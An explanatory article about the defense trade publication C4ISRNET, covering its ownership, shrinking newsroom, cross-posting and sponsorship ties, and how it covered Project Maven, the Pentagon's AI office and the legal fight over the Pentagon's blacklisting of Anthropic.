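# C4ISRNET and its coverage of military AI and autonomy

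## What C4ISRNET is, who reads it and who pays for it

C4ISRNET is an American online trade publication about military technology. It covers command networks, cyber operations, electronic warfare, space, artificial intelligence and unmanned systems. Its publisher is Sightline Media Group, which is based in Arlington, Virginia. Sightline also publishes Defense News, Federal Times, Military Times, Army Times, Navy Times, Air Force Times and Marine Corps Times.

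C4ISRNET takes its name from C4ISR, a Pentagon abbreviation for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The term covers the systems a military uses to gather information and direct its forces. These include a drone's camera, the radio link that carries its pictures, the software that sorts them and the screen where an officer views the results.

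A trade publication serves people who work in one industry and gets much of its income from companies that sell to them. Defense is an unusual industry because it has one dominant customer. Officials who buy equipment read the publication and act as sources for it. Contractors who want to reach those officials do both and also advertise. This arrangement pays for detailed reporting on programs, budget lines and contract awards that general newspapers mostly ignore. It also gives the publisher reasons to stay on good terms with nearly everyone it writes about.

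### From journal to shared newsroom

The publication began in 2002 as *C4ISR: The Journal of Net-Centric Warfare*. Net-centric warfare was the idea, then influential in the Pentagon, that forces sharing data over a common network would beat forces that did not. By 2016 the publication was called C4ISR & Networks, and in June of that year it became C4ISRNET. Sightline Media Group's *C4ISR & Networks Is Now C4ISRNET* (2016) announced a new magazine design and a new editor, Amber Corrin.

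Sightline had just changed owners. It had belonged to the newspaper company Gannett, passed to Tegna when Gannett broke up in 2015, and went in March 2016 to Regent, a Los Angeles private equity firm controlled by the investor Michael Reinstein. About 15 people lost their jobs in the sale, including Sightline's chief executive and the managing editor of Defense News, according to Breaking Defense, a competing publication. The article's writer, a former editor of Defense News, warned that such investors often treat experienced editors and reporters as a cash flow problem when they are the most valuable thing the investors have bought. This is a competitor's view, though a friendly one, and later staff lists give it some support.

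In July 2020 Sightline announced that C4ISRNET would stop producing a magazine and that its print coverage would become a regular section of Defense News, as Gildea (2020) reported for the company in *Changes to Defense News, C4ISRNET and Federal Times announced*. In the same reorganization, Sightline closed Fifth Domain, its separate cybersecurity title, and moved that coverage to C4ISRNET's website.

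C4ISRNET later lost its own reporters. It still had two in the staff list that its sister title Air Force Times carried by May 2024: Courtney Albon, who covered space and emerging technology, and Colin Demarest, who covered networks and IT. Their managing editor, Cary O'Reilly, also ran Federal Times. In July 2024 Sightline laid off staff again. Air & Space Forces Magazine called the cuts a blow to service members who relied on Sightline's journalists for daily news and independent oversight of the military. An undated list from Sightline Media Group, evidently later, shows a single merged newsroom in which only Albon still used a C4ISRNET email address. The December 2025 list at Air Force Times no longer includes Albon. It has one editor-in-chief, J.D. Simkins, over everything, and no editor, reporter or email address for C4ISRNET. Its named beats include air warfare, naval warfare, military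 communities and military history, but not networks, cyber, space or AI.

In November 2026 Sightline made its most recent senior appointment, naming Carla Babb, a former Pentagon correspondent for Voice of America, head of content for Military Times and Defense News. The announcement (Defense News, 2026) describes a "Military Times and Defense News newsroom" under Simkins and leaves out C4ISRNET. The "Cyber" and "C4ISR" links in the top menu of the Defense News site, however, lead to C4ISRNET. In practice, C4ISRNET now works as the technology pages of a larger operation, though it keeps its own name and web address.

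C4ISRNET's publicity is outdated. On its About page, which has no date, C4ISRNET still calls itself a digital brand with a magazine and says Sightline has more than 100 journalists, eight bureaus and correspondents in 14 countries. Parts of that text go back at least to the 2016 renaming, when Sightline also claimed eight bureaus. The staff lists had only about 50 names in May 2024 and 46 in December 2025, including foreign correspondents and video staff.

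The site's sections are also updated unevenly. In October 2026, C4ISRNet's *JADC2 & Comms*, which covers the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, had one story from the previous month, one from July 2025 and then several from 2024. C4ISRNet's *IT/Networks*, the subject closest to the publication's name, had nothing newer than September 2024. The newest item in C4ISRNet's *AI & ML* on 21 October 2026 was four months old and concerned AI systems at the Department of Veterans Affairs. C4ISRNET was still covering military AI that autumn, but in other sections. C4ISRNet's *Battlefield Tech* had stories on AI lie detection and on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which a reader who follows only the AI section will miss.

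### How one article appears on eight sites

Sightline publishes many articles on several of its sites at once. The page code of these articles contains two clues to their origin. The canonical address, which is the web address marked as the article's main version, usually shows which publication it belongs to. A set of tags identifies the sites that carry it.

Two articles published three years apart show the difference this can make. *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden's executive order* (Demarest, 2023) covered the Pentagon's release of the strategy on 2 November 2023. The article's canonical address is at C4ISRNET, and it has tags for C4ISRNET and Defense News. The page's code credits only Demarest, but the visible byline lists Noah Robertson, then the Pentagon reporter for Defense News, ahead of Demarest. So the article was a joint effort that belonged to C4ISRNET and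 involved one of its specialists.

Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reported on 14 October 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted roughly $50 billion to build autonomous systems in bulk. The article's canonical URL is at Military Times, but it is tagged for eight titles: Military Times, the four service papers, Federal Times, Defense News and C4ISRNET. Anyone who opens it on C4ISRNET sees that site's masthead and may well take it for C4ISRNET's reporting. Many people seem to have opened it there, since C4ISRNet's home page still had it on a short list of trending stories in November.

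Stories already moved in both directions between C4ISRNET and its sister titles before the 2024 layoffs. South (2024) wrote *Army units must trim command posts, add drones to survive* for Army Times, and C4ISRNET also carried it. A story's canonical address can also mislead readers about whose specialist knowledge is behind it. *Marines' tech chief unveils latest network, command-and-control effort* (Eckstein, 2024) has a C4ISRNET address, but Megan Eckstein was the naval warfare reporter of Defense News. Only the byline, checked against a staff list from the same period, can identify that knowledge.

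Recent section listings omit bylines but give a rough idea of where material now comes from. On 21 October 2026, the seven newest items in *Battlefield Tech* and the eight newest in C4ISRNet's *Unmanned* included three with pictures whose file names follow the pattern of the Reuters news agency. In the summary of another, a former Ukrainian defense minister speaks to Defense News. Fifteen items are a small sample, and a Reuters picture does not prove that Reuters wrote the text.

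### Readers

Sightline Media Group tells advertisers that C4ISRNET has 117,000 unique visitors and audiences of 23,000 for its newsletter, 19,000 in print and 11,000 on social media. It claims 11 million monthly unique visitors, 20 million page views and more than 300,000 print subscribers for the group as a whole.

These numbers are hard to use. Sightline gives no period for the 117,000 visitors. If the figure is monthly, C4ISRNET attracts about 1 percent as many visitors as the group claims in total, and if it is annual, the share is far smaller. "Newsletter audience" could mean everyone on the mailing list or only those who open the email. C4ISRNET has no magazine, so its print audience figure may be left over from before 2020 or may refer to people who receive Defense News. The figures appear above a 2024 copyright line, so they may also predate that summer's layoffs, and Sightline names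 no auditor for any of them. Because stories circulate between sites, the visitor count also leaves out people who read the identical text of Oliverio's article at Military Times instead of C4ISRNET.

An audience in the tens of thousands is respectable for a defense trade publication. Defense Daily (2025), a competitor, offers advertisers 32,000 weekly newsletter subscribers and 71,000 monthly page views. It reports that 35 percent of its audience are directors and 28 percent are presidents or other top executives. Sightline gives no breakdown by job level for C4ISRNET. It states that U.S. defense and intelligence officials rely on the publication, and it used almost the same sentence in the 2016 renaming announcement. The claim may be true, but Sightline cites no survey for it, and it is unknown how many readers are officials, contractor employees or neither.

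### Income

Advertising is C4ISRNET's most visible source of income. Sightline Media Group's *Media Kit and Specs* lists banner sizes for the website, phones and email, and still offers full-page print ads. Sightline gives prices only on request, so outsiders cannot tell how much each source of income contributes.

Other products look more like journalism. C4ISRNET's menu has a "Native" section for paid material laid out like ordinary articles. Featured links at the top of the site promote two white papers, one on digital money and one on the cyber workforce. Their web addresses contain the names of TRM Labs, which sells blockchain analysis, and Pluralsight, which sells technology training. Sightline markets white papers, webcasts and events to its clients as "thought leadership". The home page also has two videos in which Leonardo DRS, a defense contractor, explains why range and speed matter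 in drone-detecting radars and how faster integration helps counter drones. The videos are listed with news footage, and their short descriptions do not indicate whether the company paid.

Labels help readers only when the publisher applies them carefully. Defense News ran the announcement of Babb's appointment under a notice saying that a third-party company had written the release and that Defense News could not confirm its accuracy, but the byline was Sightline Media Group Staff.

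The "2026 Tech Disruptors List", another of the featured links, is harder to classify. Defense News (2026) described it in March as a list of executives, engineers, founders and program leaders, with criteria such as faster acquisition and measurable gains in readiness or lethality. It belongs to the Defense News Index, which Defense News (2026) launched in January as an "editorial franchise" whose honorees it selects. Neither announcement mentions an entry fee or a sponsor, and there is no evidence that anyone bought a place, but the press contact for the launch was the vice president for marketing. DefenseScoop, a competitor, is more open about the commercial side of its own awards. It invites companies to sponsor them, which is different from selling the awards themselves.

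A free list still has commercial value because the companies on it have a reason to advertise the publisher's name. When the chief technology officer of Leonardo DRS made the list, the company issued a press release, which Weekly Voice reprinted as *Leonardo DRS CTO Dr. Phil Perconti Named a 2026 Defense News Index*. Leonardo DRS therefore appears on C4ISRNET as both an honoree and a presenter of explanatory videos, and it sells equipment in a field that C4ISRNET covers as news.

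Defense News also runs a "Pitch Desk", which it lists under industry news in its menu and promotes with the words "Send us your pitch". It is unclear whether companies pay to use it.

C4ISRNET's income and reporting are most closely linked at trade shows. The biggest example is the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), where contractors exhibit and Army leaders speak. AUSA's *Show Daily Sponsorship Opportunities* describes the editorial teams of Defense News, Army Times and C4ISRNET as the "official and exclusive media partners" of the show and offers sponsorships alongside their coverage. In 2023 AUSA asked for press releases, fact sheets and contract announcements to consider for the Show Daily, the event's news publication, and in 2025 it again invited companies to send in news and advertise.

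Hegseth spoke about the $50 billion at this meeting in 2026, so Oliverio's article came out of an event where Sightline was the official media partner. The partnership is more likely to affect which stories get written than whether they are accurate, because officials choose what to announce at the event and the reporters covering it work for a company with a stake in it. It does not make this article wrong, and a defense secretary's request for $50 billion would be news anywhere.

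Events also mattered to C4ISRNET's own reporters. *Why 'JADC2' needs yet another 'C,' according to Pentagon officials* (Demarest, 2023) is built around the deputy head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and has a tag for the National Defense Industrial Association, a contractors' group. *Kitz eyes commercial software to coordinate US Army firepower* (Demarest, 2024) has a tag for the northern Virginia chapter of AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Demarest's November 2023 story on the AI strategy used a photograph of Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks at the Defense News Conference two months earlier. Sightline, which published the story, also hosted the conference.

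### Contributed opinion

Outside writers supply part of the site's content, and some of them work in the markets they discuss. Four of the eight newest entries in the networks section are opinion pieces from mid-2024. One is about AI "at the edge", meaning computing done on or near a vehicle or sensor instead of in a distant data center. It argues that the Pentagon must adopt products with a lot of computing power in the field. That could be sound engineering advice, a sales argument or both. The listing leaves out the writer's name and employer, so readers have to open the piece to judge which it might be.

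The site has at times put a company name in the byline. *Cyber tensions rising* (Coleman, 2016), for example, has "Independent Software" next to the writer's name. But a reader can learn little from a company's name about what it sells or to whom. Breaking Defense (2025) asks opinion writers who work for or advise industry or government to disclose any financial tie to their subject, and readers need that information here. A vendor's opinion piece can explain a technology well, but it is weak evidence that the Pentagon needs to buy the technology unless someone who does not sell it supports the claim.

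### Closeness to officials, and the lost press passes

The best-known complaint about military journalism is that reporters get too close to the officials they cover. James Risen, a Pulitzer-winning national security reporter, said in CJR's *The Pentagon Press Corps Is Gone* (2025) that reporters can get so close to particular generals or units that they begin to "carry water for them". Reporters covering the CIA never had press passes, and Risen thought this made them more adversarial. In the same article, a reporter for an independent outlet that covers the military rejected the charge and denied ever having softened or dropped a story to spare a source. Neither offered a systematic comparison of coverage. Risen was also speaking of the military press in general, and trade reporters have ties to contractors as well. Sightline calls its journalism independent in the same paragraph that offers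 business clients events and "thought leadership", and does not explain there how it keeps the two apart.

Risen made his remark during a fight over access. In September 2025 the Pentagon told reporters to accept new rules or lose their credentials. A revised version in October treated some ordinary requests for information as possible solicitation of a crime. On 15 October eight defense publications, including Defense News and Military Times, announced that their journalists would not sign. Defense One published their joint declaration as *Defense Trade Press Statement on Media Restrictions at the Pentagon* (2025). C4ISRNET was not a separate signatory. The Pentagon then made those who refused surrender their badges, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, so any Sightline reporter who held one gave it up.

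A federal judge ruled against the policy on 20 March 2026, in a case the New York Times had brought. Three days later the Pentagon announced a replacement and said it would appeal, and press groups accused it of adding new restrictions, according to Axios' *Press groups denounce Pentagon's new media rules* (2026). On 9 April the judge found that the replacement violated the March order.

Sightline's journalists gave up access they needed for their work when they refused to sign, which is evidence against the view that the trade press is simply captive. The effect on their coverage is less certain. CJR's *The Press Leaves the Pentagon* (2025) argues that proximity to power is not the only way to report on government, and not necessarily the best. Reporters without a badge can still use documents, Congress and sources who talk in private. They can also report from trade shows, where officials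 speak on stage and the publisher already has a place.

The only way to tell how much any of this matters is to read the articles. Three Pentagon programs can serve as test cases. Project Maven began in 2017 by applying AI to surveillance imagery. The Pentagon set up the CDAO in 2022, and in August 2023 it announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Four questions apply to the coverage of each program.

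1. Who wrote the story, and for which title? The masthead alone does not settle this.
2. What prompted it: an official announcement, a trade show, a company's news, a document or the reporter's own digging?
3. What was its source mix, meaning the share of officials, company representatives, independent experts, critics and documents among the sources it used?
4. What did later records, such as budgets, audits, contracts and court filings, show about the claims in it?

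## Project Maven and the AI companies that objected to military use

Project Maven's first software was meant to label cars, buildings and people in drone footage, according to Kate Conger, a Gizmodo reporter who covered Google's part in the program and spoke in PBS's *Amid pressure from employees, Google drops Pentagon’s Project Maven account*. With the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built later, an officer can choose an aircraft or other asset for a mission, order the strike and follow the result on surveillance feeds, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, with a settled place in the budget, by September. He also moved oversight to the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, and future contracts to the Army,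 according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Makes Palantir’s Maven an Official Program of Record*, a summary of Reuters reporting. Reuters described Maven as already the military's primary AI operating system.

Three articles that C4ISRNET carried between 2018 and 2026 originated in different ways. One is a feature on Google's withdrawal from Maven, another reports an official's speech, and the most recent is a wire story about Anthropic, an AI company that the Pentagon blacklisted. They are too few to show how common any habit is at C4ISRNET, but they show some worth watching for.

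### Google leaves Maven

Google signed a contract in September 2017 that let the Pentagon use its AI tools on drone footage. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) attributed this to people familiar with the meeting.

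Kelsey Atherton's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative* appeared in C4ISRNET on 27 July 2018, eight weeks after Greene announced the withdrawal. It recounts Maven's origins, opening with Bob Work, who in his last months as deputy defense secretary wanted the Pentagon to benefit from the technology industry's advances in data processing. A memo of 26 April 2017 created Maven under its official name, the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team.

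Atherton took the protest seriously, crediting pressure inside Google with the decision not to renew the Maven contract and with published principles in which the company ruled out AI for weapons or surveillance. C4ISRNET's caption to an Air Force photograph of a Reaper drone noted that the use of such aircraft in targeted killing had led people helping to build the software to object. Atherton also judged that the wider campaign to make technology companies refuse Pentagon work had stalled, and that judgment has held up. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that by May 2026 Google had a new Pentagon AI contract and the employees who opposed it appeared to have little leverage.

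General news organizations covering the same events focused on Google. Bloomberg described the contract as part of Greene's push to sell cloud services to the government. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to conceal the deal by working through another contractor, ECS Federal. Google executives had played the deal down as a $9 million contract, while the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

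By the larger figure, $250 million a year, Google was giving up a line of business rather than dropping a small $9 million experiment that had become embarrassing. The Intercept obtained that figure and Gizmodo broke the news of Greene's announcement, so the main disclosures came from outside the defense press. Atherton's feature is more useful on the Pentagon's side, especially who wanted the software and why.

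Whether the employees were right depends partly on how often the software mislabeled people, who checked the labels before anyone acted on them, and what happened when the checkers missed a mistake. Readers can't learn this from a contract value or a founding memo. They would need coverage of Maven, in C4ISRNET or elsewhere, that gives error rates and names whoever measured them.

These questions have become more pressing as the program has grown and moved towards the use that the protesters feared. In 2018 a defender of Maven could argue that labelling objects only helped analysts get through their footage. In 2022 C4ISRNET described the program as designed to "automatically detect potential targets", and officers can now use the Maven Smart System to order strikes.

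### A speech in Denver

In April 2022 the Pentagon was preparing to hand much of Maven to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery. The agency's director, Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, announced the move on 25 April at the GEOINT Symposium, a geospatial intelligence conference in Denver. C4ISRNET's *Intelligence agency takes over Project Maven, the Pentagon’s signature AI scheme* (2022) reported the move two days later.

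C4ISRNET's headline was too broad because it gave the impression that one agency now had the whole program. The article's opening sentence correctly stated that the NGA would take operational control of part of it. The transfer also depended on President Biden's fiscal 2023 budget, which was still a proposal. That September, DefenseScoop's *Amid a high-stakes transition, questions linger about Project Maven’s future management* (2022) reported that the Pentagon was dividing responsibility between the NGA and the new CDAO, and that many questions remained about how it would run Maven. CSIS also describes a split.

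C4ISRNET was right to report Sharp's speech as news, but an agency director has an obvious interest in how his agency's new program sounds. Defense One (2022) covered the same announcement and quoted Sharp's colleague Mark Munsell, the NGA's chief technology officer, who said that the transition would take place over the next fiscal year and that the agency was "very enthusiastic". Munsell gave a timetable, which contractors need, but did not offer an independent view of whether the move made sense. DefenseScoop's later article was more useful on that point because it started from what the Pentagon had not yet decided.

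C4ISRNET reported that the NGA was to receive Maven's labelled data and algorithms, along with responsibility for testing and evaluation. This deserved more attention than a conference story usually allows, because the agency running the software would also test it. That can be practical, since the people who know a system best often test it most thoroughly, but it makes an outside check on error rates more important.

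### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Google's management gave way to objections from employees, but at Anthropic the objections came from management itself. The company makes the Claude models, which the Pentagon began using in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). (The Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War.) In July 2025 the Pentagon included Anthropic in a $200 million AI contract. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

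In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this sequence from the appeals court's opinion.

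Hegseth and President Trump had already gone further on social media. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company, but said Anthropic would continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The law firm Wiley noted the apparent tension in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic later raised it in court and questioned why the Pentagon would keep Claude for half a year if it was dangerous enough to ban at once.

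Hegseth wanted the models available for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a real prospect of the company drawing new red lines, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

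Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, accepted that a customer who distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it, but argued that Congress requires agencies to consider that milder step before labeling a supplier a supply chain risk. The harder question was whether the Pentagon could also apply that label to Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the government uses the label for suppliers that might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The label may also scare off other customers, and Anthropic gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

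### Two laws and two results

Hegseth relied on two separate laws, so two courts examined much the same events. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the company challenged one designation, made under a 2018 law on procurement security, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It challenged the other, made under an older section of the military code, in a federal district court in San Francisco. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March, ten days before it received Hegseth's written determination.

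The San Francisco court suspended the designation before it on 26 March. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck that designation down, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Deutscher (2026) covered the ruling in *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models*, a headline that overstated the result because the designation before the D.C. Circuit still stood. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon's position, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses of it.

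The Pentagon did better in Washington, where judges refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case went on. They weighed what they called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military technology during an active conflict. On 25 September they ruled for the Pentagon, two to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the law covers. To prove retaliation for its speech, Anthropic had to show that the speech was protected, that the government had acted against the company, and that the speech had caused the action. Katsas accepted the first two points and rejected the third.

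The extracts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) show that Katsas based his reasoning on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet throughout 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon took no action against it and gave it work. In January 2026 Amodei published a long article calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. Hegseth acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas treated the insults in Hegseth's post, such as "sanctimonious rhetoric", as a poor guide to whether the action was lawful.

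The sequence is good evidence that Anthropic's opinions alone did not provoke the Pentagon. It is weaker evidence on the point Dunbar raised, why the Pentagon had to do more than stop buying. Swingle's answer was that the department needed to act quickly. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorize the action at all, and so she did not reach the free speech question. (The Clearinghouse's summary gives her view the other way round, apparently because the writer left out a "not".)

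On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive, a suggestive but short record.

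### The story C4ISRNET carried

The article on the September ruling came from Reuters, the only name in the byline. Sightline published it on the afternoon of the decision, with a canonical address at Military Times, and circulated it to C4ISRNET, Defense News and Federal Times.

The article treats the two sides fairly for a ten-paragraph story written that fast. Reuters quoted the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down during military operations, and gave Anthropic's response and its reasons for the two restrictions. Neither the White House nor the Pentagon had replied to requests for comment. The article also covers Lin's ruling from the month before, so readers don't think Anthropic had lost everywhere.

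Reuters's omissions are mostly legal. It gave the vote as 2-1 but did not name Henderson or explain her dissent. It referred to "two different laws" without identifying either, so readers can't easily see why one court could strike down a designation and another uphold one. It also left out the phrase "all lawful uses", so a reader could easily conclude that the Pentagon had specifically demanded autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had formally demanded a general clause that would have removed Anthropic's prohibitions on both. That distinction matters to the Pentagon's case, even if Anthropic had good reason to think the practical effect would be the same.

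Reuters quoted no outside expert, though the court record named many people it could have interviewed. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity all filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists only one brief supporting the Pentagon, from Thayer. The former service secretaries' opposition to the defense secretary would particularly interest C4ISRNET's readers.

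Those readers would also want to know what the ruling changed in practice. Two weeks earlier, the DefenseScoop story *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was close to replacing Anthropic's models in all its classified work. The Pentagon had therefore nearly settled much of the practical question before the court ruled, but the Reuters story does not mention this. Vincent's sources were U.S. officials, who had their own reasons to present the move as quick and orderly, so that account also needs checking against contracts and budgets.

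## The Pentagon's central AI office

Until 2022 the Pentagon ran its data and AI work through several organizations. It created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in December 2021 to oversee all of it. The office opened on a limited basis in February 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon hires Lyft machine learning expert Craig Martell* (2022), and its chief reported directly to Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary.

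The CDAO absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had founded in 2018, and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists. It also took over the Advana data platform and the work of the department's chief data officer. George Washington University also lists Maven, but C4ISRNET's 2023 account of the merger leaves it out, perhaps because part of Maven went to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

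### What it controls, and who has run it

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described the CDAO's duties in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026. The CDAO leads AI adoption across the department and writes the policy and guidance for it. The military services and defense agencies must then carry out that policy. When the CDAO makes an announcement, it is therefore often announcing what other parts of the Pentagon should do, and readers need information from those parts to find out whether they did it.

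The office also buys technology. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, though the companies still had to compete for individual orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) lists newer projects. Swarm Forge is about teams of people and machines, Agent Network would put AI agents into command systems such as Maven, and Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up simulation and testing.

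At least four people have led the office in under five years. The first, Craig Martell, came from the ride-hailing company Lyft. His only previous work with the military was as a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon hires first chief digital and AI officer from Lyft* (2022). Martell served from June 2022 to March 2024, and Radha Plumb succeeded him, according to the encyclopedia entry *Craig H. Martell*. Doug Matty led the office when it awarded the 2025 contracts, and Cameron Stanley was leading it by November 2026.

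In August 2025 the Pentagon also moved the office down the hierarchy, placing it under the undersecretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, so its chief no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* called the move "head-scratching" because it treated AI as a research project when the real difficulty was getting the forces to use it. Use of Maven has grown quickly since then, but much of the push came from an order by Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, whose post the CDAO used to report to. The growth is therefore about as consistent with the Council's argument as with the Pentagon's.

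### Two stories from 2023

C4ISRNET still had a specialist on this beat in 2023. A Pentagon press briefing prompted its November article on the data and AI strategy, by Noah Robertson and Colin Demarest. The two officials they quoted on the strategy, Martell and Hicks, were the ones presenting it. Martell described the technology as an "unprecedented opportunity". Hicks assured reporters that people would remain responsible for the use of deadly force and would control every decision about strategic nuclear weapons.

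The reporters improved the article by adding context from their own knowledge. They called the military use of generative AI controversial and mentioned cyberattacks and disinformation, though they did not attribute these worries to any particular critic. They also pointed out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to cyber operations, where military leaders increasingly wanted autonomy. A reader relying on Hicks's assurances could easily have missed this gap in the rules.

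In the article, Hicks spoke of more than 180 instances in which generative AI might help, and the reporters added that the department had more than 685 AI-related projects in early 2021. GAO's 2026 report gives 378 "use cases", or specific situations in which the Pentagon uses AI, though CDAO officials thought the true number was probably higher. These figures count different things, so they don't show whether military AI grew or shrank.

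Robertson and Demarest described the strategy as a more mature version of a 2018 document, and GAO confirms that it replaced both the 2018 AI strategy and a 2020 data strategy. In March 2024 the CDAO issued guidance that included a yearly check on whether the strategy needed updating, as GAO had recommended.

The Pentagon made less progress on its AI workforce. GAO asked it to set a timeline for defining and identifying that workforce. The department partially agreed, planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money to finish. By September 2025 it had given GAO no update. Such problems rarely come up at a launch, and a reporter has to go back a year or two later to find them.

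In August 2023, C4ISRNET reported from a National Defense Industrial Association conference that officials were increasingly adding a C to the name of JADC2, the plan to link up the military services. The C in CJADC2 stood for "combined", or working with allies. Margie Palmieri, the CDAO's deputy chief, said the department wanted to signal that it fights alongside allies "all the time".

Demarest supported Palmieri's account by citing a remark made the month before by Admiral Chris Grady, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and named two more senior officers who had used the new term. All four were current or recently retired officials using the department's preferred wording. But Demarest called the new name a "quadrisyllabic tongue-twister" and noted that the Army and Air Force had used it in a 2020 agreement.

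The article's more useful information comes later. The CDAO was running a series of experiments to shape the network and was responsible for building a software layer to collect data from different sources and present it in one understandable form. An allied officer would care far more about whether that software worked than about the extra letter. Palmieri and Grady could explain what they intended, but only test results or the people using the system could show how well it performed.

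### The official who buys the models

By June 2026 Michael was the Pentagon's chief technology officer and oversaw the CDAO. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reported his remarks at a Washington Post event on 4 June. The article is from Military Times, and Sightline also circulated it to C4ISRNET. Michael said he was worried about the "cyber weapons" that AI companies were releasing and gave Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. He said the companies had to be "careful and thoughtful".

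Stassis linked the remarks to warnings from members of Congress and to an executive order President Trump had issued two days earlier, which set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. Michael was not a neutral judge of Anthropic. Three months earlier, his department had declared the company a supply chain risk because it would not drop its limits on military use.

Michael's request does not contradict the Pentagon's position in that dispute, because a government can want criminals and foreign states kept away from a dangerous model while insisting on every lawful use of it for itself. The weakness is that no one can check a standard like "careful and thoughtful." A security researcher could have told readers which safeguards would make a model like Mythos harder to misuse, and someone from Anthropic could have said which of those safeguards Mythos already had.

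On 21 October 2026, this article was still the fourth-newest item on C4ISRNet's AI page, which had nothing newer than 23 June. In the meantime, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" and GAO had published its report. C4ISRNet put newer AI stories, such as one in late September about AI-powered command software from the French company Thales, under "Battlefield Tech".

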